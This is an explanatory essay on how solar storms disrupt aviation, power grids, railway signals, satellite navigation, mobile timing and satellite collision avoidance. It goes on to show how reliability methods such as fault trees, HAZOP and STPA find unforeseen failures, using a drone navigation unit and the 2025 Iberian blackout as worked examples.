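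In September 2017, solar flares interrupted shortwave radio in the Caribbean while emergency workers were relying on it to respond to Hurricane Irma. Redmon and colleagues later documented the disruption in the journal *Space Weather*. The flares and the hurricane were independent, but the flares mattered so much because the hurricane had already damaged the ordinary communication networks and left people dependent on radio.

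The Sun can also emit a burst of radio noise that drowns out weak signals. Hapgood and colleagues cite a burst in December 2006 that disrupted satellite navigation across the sunlit side of the Earth, and a smaller one in November 2015 that disrupted air traffic control radars in Belgium, Estonia and Sweden. Their worst case is an hour of noise twice as strong as in 2006. If a drone lost its position during such a burst, its operator might turn to radar to find it. Radar works differently from satellite navigation, but both rely on detecting faint radio signals, so the same noise could disable both.

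### The next few hours: bit flips

A fast particle leaves a trail of electric charge as it passes through a chip. If the charge is large enough, it can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. In orbit, protons and heavier ions from the Sun do this directly. At airliner altitudes, most bit flips come from neutrons, which incoming particles release when they hit nitrogen and oxygen in the air.

In a once-in-100-years solar particle event, the neutron flux rises to 2,400 times its normal level at 40,000 feet and high latitudes, and to 120 times on the ground at the latitude of London. These figures are extrapolations. The strongest solar particle event that instruments have recorded, in February 1956, produced a 50-fold increase on the ground at Leeds, and calculations imply an increase of about 1,000-fold for high-latitude flights. More than three quarters of the particles arrived in the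 first hour, so an airline would have little time to reroute aircraft in a similar event.

Redundant computers help against bit flips because a particle usually strikes only one of them. But a storm raises the failure rate of all the computers at once. Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 of a serious upset in any hour, and the system fails if two have an upset in the same hour. With independent upsets, the probability of failure is about

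3*p*² = 3 × (10⁻⁵)² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

If the storm multiplies *p* by 2,400, the probability of failure rises by a factor of 2,400², or nearly 6 million, to about 0.17 per cent an hour. The particles still strike each computer independently, but over calm and stormy hours combined, double failures are far more common than the average upset rate predicts. Faster recovery makes double failures less likely because two upsets have less time to overlap.

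The best-known recent case has only a conjectural link to a solar storm. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly lost altitude, injuring several people, and diverted to Tampa. A month later Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed for flight control, and it called for a fix on about 6,000 aircraft, in most cases a return to an earlier version of the software. Space-weather researchers questioned the solar explanation because no strong radiation storm was under way that day. A possible alternative is a cosmic ray from outside the solar system, since these cause bit flips even when the sun is quiet. The fix suggests that Airbus thought the newer software handled corrupt data badly, a weakness that would matter whatever the source of the particle.

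An alarm for this hazard is easy to get wrong. The NOAA scale for radiation storms counts protons with energies above 10 million electronvolts, but only those above about 400 million release enough neutrons to matter at airliner altitudes. A storm can therefore rate highly on the scale without affecting airliners. Hapgood and colleagues consider the scale wholly inappropriate for airline decisions and propose one based on neutron monitors on the ground.

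The effects on satellites last longer. Upsets can interrupt their services for days, and in the following week high-energy electrons can build up charge inside insulating parts until it discharges. The discharge may damage circuits or produce false signals that make the satellite malfunction. Operators must then restore many satellites with their usual ground staff.

### The cloud arrives: currents in the ground

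The geomagnetic storm begins perhaps 15 hours to three days after the eruption. As the magnetic field at the surface changes, it induces an electric field in the ground. The electric field drives a current up through the earthed connection of one transformer, along the power line and back into the ground through another. In the British worst case, the magnetic field changes by 5,000 nanotesla in a minute, and the electric field peaks above 20 volts per kilometre. At 20 volts per kilometre, the voltage along a 50-kilometre line is 1,000 volts. If the whole circuit has a resistance of 5 ohms, the current is 200 amperes, which is within the modelled range of tens to hundreds of amperes for a substation.

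A transformer is built for alternating current, which magnetises its iron core first in one direction and then in the other. The storm's current changes so slowly that it acts like direct current and pushes the magnetisation to one side. For part of each cycle, the core then saturates, meaning it can't be magnetised any further. Stray magnetic fields heat other parts of the transformer, the grid's voltage sags, and the transformer distorts the current in ways that automatic protective relays may mistake for a fault. Like the sea mines, these relays are working as designed, but the signal they respond to doesn't have its usual cause. If they disconnect equipment, the voltage can sag further and trigger more disconnections.

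A solar storm collapsed Quebec's grid on 13 March 1989. Protection systems disconnected devices that were holding the voltage steady, and the grid failed within about a minute and a half. Some six million people lost power, most for around nine hours. This is the clearest observed case of a solar storm causing a general infrastructure failure, although a grid with different lines, geology and protection settings may respond quite differently. The storm of May 2024, the strongest in about two decades, did not damage Great Britain's grid.

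The British worst case of 5,000 nanotesla in a minute is well above these observations. The largest change measured in the UK is 1,100, also in March 1989, and the largest on record in the past four decades or so is about 2,700, in southern Sweden in 1982. The worst-case figure comes from extreme value statistics, so it is as uncertain as any estimate from the fitted tail of a distribution. Local damage could also outlast the storm by months, because replacing a transformer takes one to two months if there is a spare elsewhere in the country, and much longer if the grid operator has to order a new one.

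Solar storms can also disrupt automatic railway signals. Many signals depend on a track circuit, in which an electric current runs through the rails of one section to a relay. A train's wheels divert the current, and the relay then registers the section as occupied. Currents from a storm can make an empty section appear occupied, which delays trains, or an occupied one appear empty, which can turn a red signal green. Hapgood and colleagues cite models of the West Coast Main Line and a Glasgow–Edinburgh route in which a storm expected once in 100 or 200 years causes several failures of both kinds. The dangerous failure, in which an occupied section appears empty, is most likely when the train is at the end of the section farthest from the relay.

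Observers noticed storms interfering with British railway signals as early as the 1880s, but the modern record is poor. The current from a storm doesn't damage the track circuit, which works normally again once the current subsides, so an engineer who inspects it afterwards may find nothing wrong. Some failures caused by storms are therefore probably recorded under other causes, or under none. An automatic train whose software was trained or tested on those records could not link the failures to solar storms.

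### Position and time

Satellite navigation works by measuring how long signals take to arrive. Free electrons in the ionosphere delay the signals, and a geomagnetic storm changes the number of electrons along the path. At the main GPS frequency, 6 × 10¹⁶ electrons per square metre of path add about 1 metre to the apparent distance to a satellite. The highest value measured at middle latitudes, in October 2003, was 250 × 10¹⁶, which adds about 42 metres for a satellite directly overhead. The worst case of 350 × 10¹⁶ would add 58 metres, and the error could be two or three times as large for satellites lower in the sky.

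Receivers normally correct for most of this delay. Some calculate it by comparing two frequencies, which the electrons delay by different amounts. Others rely on a service that measures the delay at a reference station and broadcasts a correction. That correction is accurate only if the delay is much the same at the receiver and changes little before the correction is applied. In the worst case, the delay can differ by 0.8 metres for every kilometre of distance and change by 38 metres in a minute. A receiver 50 kilometres from the station could then have an error of 40 metres after applying a correction that was exactly right at the station.

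Small irregularities in the ionosphere also make the signal flicker so strongly that a receiver may lose it, even if the receiver compares two frequencies. Hapgood and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, position errors would exceed 100 metres and service would drop out repeatedly over several days, for seconds to tens of minutes at a time. A second satellite system, such as Europe's Galileo, gives a receiver more signals to choose from, but they all cross the same ionosphere and can be disrupted together.

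The errors observed so far are smaller. TechRadar's *Researchers report on a solar storm that caused a GPS glitch* describes a 2026 paper in *Geophysical Research Letters* on the storm of November 2025, when positions in parts of the United States were off by as much as 10 metres. Tangermann (2026), in *Researchers Alarmed as GPS Readings Suddenly Veer Off by 33 Feet*, covers the same paper but reports errors of "over 33 feet" (about 10 metres). About 10 metres is a fair reading of both accounts, though it is a maximum in the first and a minimum in the second.

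A position error of 10 metres is nearly the width of three motorway lanes. Both articles mention self-driving cars in connection with crashes, but TechRadar notes that the study gives no details of any incident involving one. The link between the November storm and a crash is conjecture. Robotaxis that compare lidar and camera images with a detailed map can find their lane without satellites, as long as the map is current and they have a rough starting position. A delivery drone over open water, or a tractor in a field without landmarks, has far fewer ways to find its position without satellites.

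The solar storm of May 2024 disrupted tractors during the planting season, when many American farmers rely on satellite guidance to keep their rows straight. TechRadar reports an estimated cost to US agriculture of about $500 million. *A worst-case solar storm could knock out satellites, GPS and power grids* gives the loss as $500 billion, which must be a misprint, since all American farms together sell roughly that much in a year. The smaller figure is also uncertain because it depends on how much the delayed planting reduced the harvest.

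Mobile phone networks get their time from the same satellites. Many 5G networks alternate between sending and receiving on one frequency, so neighbouring masts have to switch at the same moment, typically within about 1.5 microseconds of a common reference. Light travels 10 metres in 0.033 microseconds, so an error like that of November 2025 would barely affect the timing. Losing the signal is more serious, because the mast must rely on its own clock. A clock that gains or loses one part in 100 billion drifts by 0.86 microseconds a day and would reach the limit after about 42 hours. It would easily stay within the limit during interruptions of tens of minutes, even if they recurred for several days. A cheap clock that drifts 100 times as fast would reach the limit in 25 minutes.

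These figures suggest that masts with good clocks would lose power before their clocks became too inaccurate. Backup batteries at a mast often last only hours, so an outage as long as Quebec's could shut down part of the network. A solar storm might also cause widespread loss of mobile service by disrupting satellite timing alone, but this is conjecture, and operators could largely rule it out by testing how long their clocks stay accurate without satellite signals.

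### Crowded orbits

A geomagnetic storm also heats the upper atmosphere, and the expanding air slows satellites in low orbit. The effect starts near the poles and spreads to the equator in three to four hours. In May 2024, air density at an altitude of 400 kilometres rose sixfold, according to Discover Magazine, which reports on a study by William Parker and Richard Linares of MIT. A Russian satellite, Kanopus-V 3, normally lost 38 metres of altitude a day, but during the storm it lost about 180. Past storms have raised the density to as much as nine times normal. In a model of a once-in-a-century storm, it rises to about 15 times normal, with a large margin of error.

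A small error in altitude soon becomes a large error in position, because a lower satellite circles the Earth faster. If a satellite's orbit is lower than predicted by a height *h*, it gets ahead of its predicted position by

3π*h*

on every orbit. For an error of 100 metres, this is 940 metres per orbit, or about 14 kilometres after a day of 15 orbits. Forecasts of the storm were not good enough to prevent such errors in May 2024. Parker and Linares found that they underpredicted its strength beforehand and overpredicted it in the days afterwards.

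Automation made the problem harder because many modern satellites correct their altitude without waiting for a command, and thousands did so at about the same time. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of all satellites manoeuvred in the three days during and after the storm. Each correction was sensible for the satellite that made it, but it made every earlier prediction of that satellite's path obsolete. Collision warnings were unreliable for several days. In the storm of March 1989, by contrast, the North American air defence command lost track of thousands of objects mainly because drag had moved them, and it took many days to find them again. Records of earlier storms contain nothing like the mass manoeuvres of 2024.

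### The CRASH Clock

Thiele and colleagues propose the CRASH Clock as a measure of how much low orbit depends on satellites avoiding each other. It is the expected time to a collision between tracked objects if all manoeuvres stop. The calculation assumes that objects at each altitude move at random, like molecules in a gas.

Consider a shell of volume *V* that contains identical satellites at a density of *n* per cubic kilometre. Two satellites collide if their centres pass close enough, and *A* is the area of the target that each one presents to the other. At a relative speed *v*, a satellite sweeps out a volume *Av* every second and so has *nAv* collisions a second on average. Multiplying this by the number of satellites, *nV*, counts every collision twice, once for each satellite involved. The collision rate for the shell is therefore

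Γ = ½*n*²*AvV*

and the expected time to a collision is τ = 1/Γ. For a shell 30 kilometres thick around the main altitude of Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, *n* is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, *A* is 300 square metres and *v* is 10 kilometres per second. This gives about 1.1 collisions per million seconds, or one every 10.7 days in that shell alone. The full calculation adds the rates for all altitudes and types of object. Because density enters as a square, doubling the number of satellites in the same shell makes collisions four times as frequent.

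The first version of the paper left out the factor of ½ and gave a value of 2.8 days for June 2025. The revised value is 5.5 days. According to the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page, the paper was revised after community feedback. Both versions show the same decline. The revised value for January 2018, before the large constellations, was 164 days.

The other main uncertainty is the target area. An area of 300 square metres treats each satellite as a ball about 10 metres across. The expected time is inversely proportional to the area, so treating the satellites as balls about 5 metres across, with a quarter of the area, would raise the June 2025 value from 5.5 days to 22. Real satellites are mostly thin panels, and the right area depends on which way they face and on whether a glancing hit to a panel would destroy the satellite.

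An expected time of 5.5 days does not mean that the first 5 days are safe. If collisions occur at a constant rate, the probability of at least one within a time *t* is

P = 1 − exp(−*t*/τ)

| Case | τ | Within 24 hours | Within 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, first version | 2.8 days | 30% | 66% |
| June 2025, revised | 5.5 days | 17% | 42% |
| June 2025, target areas a quarter as large | 22 days | 4% | 13% |
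| January 2026, revised | 3.8 days | 23% | 55% |

The Weather Network's *CRASH Clock* reports that the clock had fallen to 3.8 days by 26 January 2026, which corresponds to a 23 per cent chance of a collision within 24 hours. If the target areas were a quarter as large, the January value would be about 15 days and the chance 6 per cent. The range of 6 to 23 per cent is a better guide than either figure alone.

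A simulation of the actual orbits in June 2025 produced close passes at rates within a factor of two of the first version's formula, which supports treating satellites as a gas, though the simulation did not include atmospheric drag. The clock also excludes objects too small to track, so the time to a damaging collision of any kind could be shorter. Thiele and colleagues stress that the clock does not measure the start of a runaway chain of collisions, which would take decades or centuries to develop.

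A solar storm might not bring about the condition that the clock assumes, which is that satellites stop manoeuvring. In May 2024 satellites manoeuvred more than usual, but predictions of objects' positions failed. If errors in position grow to several kilometres, an operator can no longer tell which satellites are on course to collide, and moving one of them may do little good. The collision rate should then approach the clock's rate even though the thrusters still work. This is a reasonable inference, but nobody has observed it happening.

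The absence of a known collision in May 2024 is weak evidence that avoidance kept working during the storm. Even with τ at 5.5 days and no useful avoidance, the chance of getting through three days without a collision would have been 58 per cent. There were also fewer satellites then than in June 2025, which made a collision less likely. In normal conditions, avoidance clearly matters. Starlink satellites made 144,404 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2025, about one every 1.8 minutes.

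### When the links meet

A solar storm can cause an infrastructure failure, as in Quebec, or coincide with one, as the flares during Hurricane Irma did. Either way, an autonomous machine is at risk mainly when its backup depends on something that has also failed. A designer can check each backup for this kind of dependency.

| Function lost | Backup | Effect of the same storm on the backup |
|---|---|---|
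| GPS | Galileo or another satellite system | Its signals cross the same disturbed ionosphere |
| GPS | Motion sensors | No effect from the ionosphere, but their position error grows with time |
| GPS | Lidar and a stored map | No effect from the ionosphere, provided there are landmarks |
| Satellite phone at about the GPS frequency | Shortwave radio | Flares and particles can black it out |
| Mobile network | Satellite link above 3 gigahertz | Little flicker, but the ground station needs power |
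| Mains electricity | Battery or generator | No direct effect, but it runs down |

A backup can look similar to the failed system but be much safer. Satellite links above 3 gigahertz, for example, are not significantly affected by the flicker that interrupts GPS. A designer who groups technologies under "satellite" and "ground" would miss this, because frequency matters more than the transmitter's location.

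Undersea cables are also fairly robust, though some accounts have described them as a weak point. In February 1958 a storm induced 2,650 volts in a transatlantic cable, then 2,100 volts in the opposite direction seven minutes later, but cable designers already allow for such voltages in the power supply. The cables also have a much higher resistance than power lines, so a storm drives far less current through them. Hapgood and colleagues point out that some studies overstated the danger by assuming similar currents in both. They still worry that operators of new cables may have little experience of severe storms, because there were none between 2004 and 2023.

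For a robotaxi fleet, the chain might run as follows. A voltage collapse cuts power to a city's traffic lights, and hundreds of cars request remote help within minutes, as many did in the San Francisco blackout. As the backup batteries in mobile phone masts run down, some cars can no longer reach a remote assistant. Satellite positioning is off by tens of metres, so cars that have to restart have trouble locating themselves on the map, and the company cannot tell recovery crews exactly where to go. The grid collapse and the cars stalling at dark traffic lights have precedents, and positioning errors of tens of metres are consistent with models. The sequence as a whole is conjecture, and its likelihood depends on details that differ between companies, such as how a car finds its position after a restart.

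The effects of solar eruptions can also combine with each other. The Earth's magnetic field normally shields aircraft away from the poles. In the British worst case, the neutron flux at 40,000 feet is therefore about 20 times higher over northern Scotland than over London. A geomagnetic storm weakens this shield. If a second eruption sends fast particles while the geomagnetic storm from the first is still under way, flights far to the south could encounter radiation that their operators expect only near the poles. This would not appear in records of radiation storms in calm magnetic conditions or of geomagnetic storms without fast particles.

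The danger can also outlast the storm. Suppose a region waits two months for a replacement transformer, and in that time a heatwave or other strain could bring down its weakened grid. If such strains come once a year on average, and at any time of year, the chance of at least one during the repair is 1 − exp(−2/12), or about 15 per cent. Another solar storm could also hit during the recovery. In 1859 the Carrington storm followed another strong one within a few days. Today a second storm could arrive while batteries are flat, generators are short of fuel and satellite operators are still searching for objects that the first one moved.

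## How reliability engineers look for failures that have never happened

To check each backup against a solar storm, a designer must first think of the storm, so reliability engineers also need methods that work when nobody has a particular event in mind. Most of these methods start from a machine's design rather than its accident record, so they can reveal failures that have never occurred.

### A navigation unit with a backup

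A delivery drone's navigation unit, for example, might have a satellite receiver as its main channel and a set of motion sensors as its backup. The sensors estimate the drone's position by adding up its movements since the last satellite fix. A small program, the selector, normally passes the satellite position to the flight controls and switches to the backup if the receiver fails. One power supply feeds the whole unit.

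The US military introduced failure mode and effects analysis in 1949. Engineers using it list every part of a machine, every way each part can fail, and what each failure would do to the whole machine.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the drone | When it comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Sends nothing | Selector switches to the backup | At once |
| Satellite receiver | Sends a plausible but wrong position | Drone leaves its route | When the backup disagrees, if it does |
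| Motion sensors | Stop working | None while the receiver works | At the next test |
| Selector | Cannot switch | None while the receiver works | At the next test, or when the receiver fails |
| Power supply | Goes dead | Drone loses both channels | At once |

Dead motion sensors or a jammed selector make no difference to an ordinary flight, so they can go unnoticed for months unless somebody tests for them. The table helps engineers find such failures, but it lists each one separately, and a drone with a backup is mainly at risk from two failures in combination.

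Fault trees deal with combinations. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised them in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from the outcome to avoid, here a drone with no usable position, and works down to the combinations that would produce it. The drone loses its position if the power supply fails, or if the receiver fails and either the backup or the selector fails too. Let *w*, *a*, *b* and *s* be the probabilities per flight that the power supply, the receiver, the backup and the selector fail. If all four are small and the failures independent, the probability of losing the position is about

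*w* + *a*(*b* + *s*)

Suppose the receiver and the backup each fail once in 1,000 flights, the selector once in 10,000 and the power supply once in 100,000. The total failure rate is then 1.1 in 100,000 flights, and the power supply accounts for 90 per cent of it, although it is by far the most reliable part.

An event tree runs in the other direction, from a starting event to its possible outcomes. The *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 US government analysis of nuclear plants, used such trees on a large scale. Suppose the drone's receiver fails in flight. The selector fails to switch to the backup in 1 case in 10,000, and after a successful switch the backup fails in 1 case in 1,000. If either fails, an emergency landing succeeds nine times out of ten. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch and adding the results for the branches that end in a crash gives about one crash from receiver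 failure in 9 million flights.

Engineers can calculate this figure even if no drone has ever crashed this way. They need to know how often each part fails and how the parts connect, as in the earlier example of the storm and the outage. But a fault tree leaves out any failure path that nobody thought to draw, and its arithmetic is valid only if the parts fail independently.

### The beta factor

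If the receiver and the backup fail independently, they fail together once in a million flights. The simplest correction for common-cause failure is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced for nuclear plants in the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both channels at once. If *Q* is the probability that a given channel fails, the probability that both fail is about

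β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)²

With *Q* at 1 in 1,000 and β at 10 per cent, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. The two channels therefore fail together about once in 10,000 flights, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. In the fault tree, the probability that the drone loses its position rises tenfold, to 1.1 in 10,000, and the power supply becomes a minor contributor. A third channel would cut the rate to one in a billion if failures were independent, but in the simple model it would barely change the 1 in 10,000, because the shared causes would disable the third channel too.

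In 1972, a DC-10 airliner lost much of its control system to a single cause. Thomas describes in *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop* how a cargo door blew out in flight and part of the cabin floor collapsed, severing control lines that ran along it. The pilot, Bryce McCormick, had earlier trained himself to fly with the engines alone. Because this method did not depend on the severed lines, he was able to land without loss of life.

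A new design has no record from which to calculate β, so engineers either borrow a value from older equipment, often starting at 10 per cent in nuclear work, or score the design against a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, awards points for physical separation, different technologies, testing and staff training. Engineers convert the total into a β between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors, with 10 per cent for those with the weakest defences. The scale is based on expert judgement, and its usefulness depends on whether the new design resembles the equipment those experts had in mind.

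Checking β (the share of channel failures that disable both channels) by experience takes a long time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that β is below 10 per cent, an operator would need to see about 29 failures of one channel, all with the other still working. At one failure in 1,000 flights, that would take about 29,000 flights. The result would still be an average over ordinary conditions. If a rare solar storm could disable both channels, β during the storm might be close to 100 per cent.

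The model does have the advantage of leaving room for shared causes that nobody has named. It gives no help in finding them.

### Deviations and guide words

Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team takes each flow in the design, states what should happen, and applies a fixed list of guide words to that statement. In the drone, for example, the receiver should send the selector the current position once a second. With "no", nothing arrives, and with "less", a position arrives only every ten seconds. "Part of" might mean a horizontal position without a height. With "late", the position is correct but two seconds old, so a drone flying at 15 metres per second is 30 metres from the position its controls are using. With "other than", the team might consider a position that belongs to another place.

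For each deviation, the team then looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The list makes people consider deviations that have never occurred in a machine of this kind. They still have to recognise which deviations matter, and because they examine one flow at a time, they can miss harm that arises only when several flows deviate together.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, raise a more basic objection to the traditional methods. Those methods trace accidents to parts that fail or flows that deviate, but a system can also have an accident when every part meets its specification. They cite the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs registered the landing. Those sensors normally also produced false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements didn't mention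 this. The most probable cause of the loss is that the false signals made the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, though investigators could recover no data from the landing to confirm it.

### STPA on one command

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents of this kind. STPA treats safety as a control problem. Each controller, human or software, issues commands based on a process model, which is its current picture of what it controls. Feedback updates that picture. Thomas (2020) sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen.

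According to Thomas (2013), a control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it when safety requires it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The selector's command to switch to the backup is one control action in the navigation unit.

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The satellite position is 90 metres wrong, but the selector keeps using it |
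| Given when it is unsafe | The satellite position is good and the motion sensors have drifted |
| Given too late | The drone has already left its flight corridor |
| Continued too long | Satellite signals have returned, but the drone still relies on the backup |

Relying on motion sensors for too long is dangerous because their errors accumulate. If a sensor overstates acceleration by a constant 0.001 metres per second squared, the position error is 1.8 metres after one minute but 180 metres after ten.

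The analyst next works out why the selector might fail to switch. Suppose it switches when the two positions differ by more than 20 metres, and the backup resets its position to match the satellite receiver's every second. During a solar storm, the satellite position might drift by 10 centimetres per second. The backup copies this error at each reset, so the two positions never differ by more than about 10 centimetres. After 15 minutes both are wrong by 90 metres, but the selector's process model still represents the receiver as working well.

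No part has broken in this scenario. The backup does what its designers specified, and regular satellite corrections improve its accuracy on every ordinary flight. The remedy is a new requirement, such as making the backup also keep an estimate that excludes the last few minutes of satellite fixes. Engineers could add this scenario to a fault tree once someone had thought of it, but they would not have found it by studying the failure rates of the parts.

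Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that the older methods found, plus others, at lower cost. This is the developers' own summary, and it refers readers to workshops devoted to the method, so it is weaker evidence than an independent trial. STPA also supplies no probabilities, so a company that finds 300 unsafe control actions still has to decide which to deal with first. And an analyst who had never heard of ionospheric drift would probably not have written the scenario above.

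### Two standards for unlisted hazards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, applies similar thinking to road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as those caused by a sensor's limits or a gap in the specification. The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the system behaves safely in them. For the drone, a brief loss of satellite signal under a bridge is known and safe, and radio jamming near an airport may be known and hazardous. The slow drift was a hazard nobody knew about until the STPA found it, and a redesign could then make it safe. The remaining scenarios are safe, but they can't count as evidence because nobody has considered them.

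Developers have to reduce both known and unknown hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can measure progress on the known hazards, but for the unknown ones they have to rely on how often new tests still reveal a hazard. No practical amount of test driving can set a tight upper limit on how often very rare events happen.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, assumes that some surprises will remain at release. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. Developers attach measurable indicators to the claims in this argument and keep monitoring those indicators while the product is in service. The drone's safety case might claim that the two positions differ by more than 20 metres at most once in 10,000 flights. If the fleet's logs show it happening once in 1,000,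 the claim is false and the company has to find out why, even if no drone has crashed.

This turns small surprises into warnings, but only if they come before the large one and leave a trace in something the company measures. The slow drift meets neither condition. A storm could affect the whole fleet in the same hour, so there might be no smaller surprise beforehand, and the two positions would agree throughout, so comparing them would not reveal the drift.

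### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The 2025 collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids is a good test of these methods because it combined familiar failures in a new way. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, convened 49 experts to investigate it. Their final report, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), describes it as the first blackout in continental Europe in which generators disconnected in a cascade as the voltage rose.

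Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one can produce it. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so voltage control has to be local.

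Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant cut its output, it absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. Only ten conventional power stations were adjusting their reactive power to control voltage that day, fewer than usual, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were.

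About half an hour before the collapse, power and voltage began to oscillate. The operators reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. These measures stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because each line now carried less current and fewer reactors were absorbing reactive power. The table combines figures from ENTSO-E's slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), with Bialek's account of the same investigation. The last row uses Digital Substation's totals for the demand that lost supply.

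| Time | Event | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Oscillation within Iberia | |
| 12:19–12:22 | Oscillation between Iberia and eastern Europe | |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output | about 500 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units drop out | 208 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Net demand on local networks rises, partly because rooftop panels disconnect | about 317 MW |
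| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the plants behind it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the collapse is complete | 25,638 MW in Spain, 5,900 MW in Portugal |

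*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates the effect on reactive power. At a typical power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) for each megawatt of output, so the initial reduction of 500 MW removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. The disconnection near Granada removed another 165 MVAr. Each loss raised the voltage at other plants, whose protective relays then disconnected them.

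Many relays acted before the grid had reached its legal voltage limit. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the 400-kilovolt network there was at 417.9 kilovolts, below the Spanish maximum of 435. Some relays measured the voltage inside a plant or on the far side of a transformer, where it could be higher. Others were set below the required level. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to protect the grid when generation falls short, operated as designed but raised the voltage further by disconnecting equipment that was absorbing reactive power. Bialek notes that blocking it would not have prevented the blackout.

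WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the experts' warning that their list of disconnections may be incomplete and that plant owners often had no fault recordings to hand over. The experts could not establish a cause for most of the disconnections in the second before the final collapse.

### Why nobody caught the combination

People in the industry knew about many of the weaknesses before the Iberian blackout. Spain's grid operator had identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). Spanish operators switched shunt reactors by hand, whereas France can connect about half of its shunt reactors automatically. Spain's rules let the network run at up to 435 kilovolts and required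 some generators to stay connected only up to that level. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 grid incident in south-east Europe.

Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez (2026), in *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, also find warnings in the measurements: rapid, uncontrolled voltage changes in the week before the blackout and an alarm as early as 31 January. They argue that tracking voltage over time is not enough to detect such instability, and propose monitoring the voltage's rate of change.

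Other weaknesses were much harder to see. Grid operators had little information on rooftop panels or on the actual settings of relays in private plants. Several conventional power stations were also absorbing less reactive power than they should have, and the rules set no penalty for this.

Operators routinely test whether the grid can survive the loss of any single large component, and Digital Substation reports that the Iberian grid had passed this test that morning. Albustami and Taha point out that such calculations cover flows and voltages on the transmission network once it has settled. They leave out the voltages that relays inside the plants measure, so they miss the possibility that one disconnection will trigger the next. Research on voltage stability had also focused on voltages that fall too low.

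The older reliability methods could easily have repeated these omissions. In a failure mode analysis, the needless disconnection of one solar plant is a minor event, since the grid can replace its output. A fault tree would need many plants to disconnect together. If ten plants each had a 1 per cent chance of disconnecting in a given minute, and these events were independent, the probability of all ten disconnecting in that minute would be 1 in 10²⁰. A beta factor would raise that probability enormously, but it represents a shared cause that strikes all the plants at once, whereas in Spain each disconnection helped to cause the next. An event tree that began with the oscillations would have branched on whether the operators damped them, and since they did, that branch would have ended in success.

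HAZOP should have worked better, since "more voltage" is among the first deviations a team would consider. But to predict the blackout, the team would have had to trace the effects of higher voltage from the grid into plants owned by other companies.

STPA seems to fit the case best. According to EPRI Journal (2025), operators gave the command to disconnect a reactor because they were concerned about low voltage during the oscillations. An analyst would have treated that command as a control action and asked when it is unsafe. It is unsafe, for example, when lines are lightly loaded and few plants can absorb more reactive power, or when operators can't reverse it in time. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and the rest needed manual switching. The experts concluded that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds.

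That analysis was done after the blackout, when it was far easier to pick out the right command. A complete STPA of the Spanish grid beforehand would have produced a long list of unsafe actions, and this one might have ranked low on it for years. Albustami and Taha offer something closer to a working tool, which calculates whether the next disturbance would push any relay past its setting. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every disturbance that led to a further disconnection. But they designed it with this blackout in mind, and it needs relay data that Spanish operators often lacked.

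### Whether such accidents are foreseeable

The sociologist Charles Perrow would have doubted that better analysis could solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling, where one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. Safety devices add more interactions. Much of the Iberian sequence fits this description, since relays that protect individual plants drove the cascade, which was over within 90 seconds.

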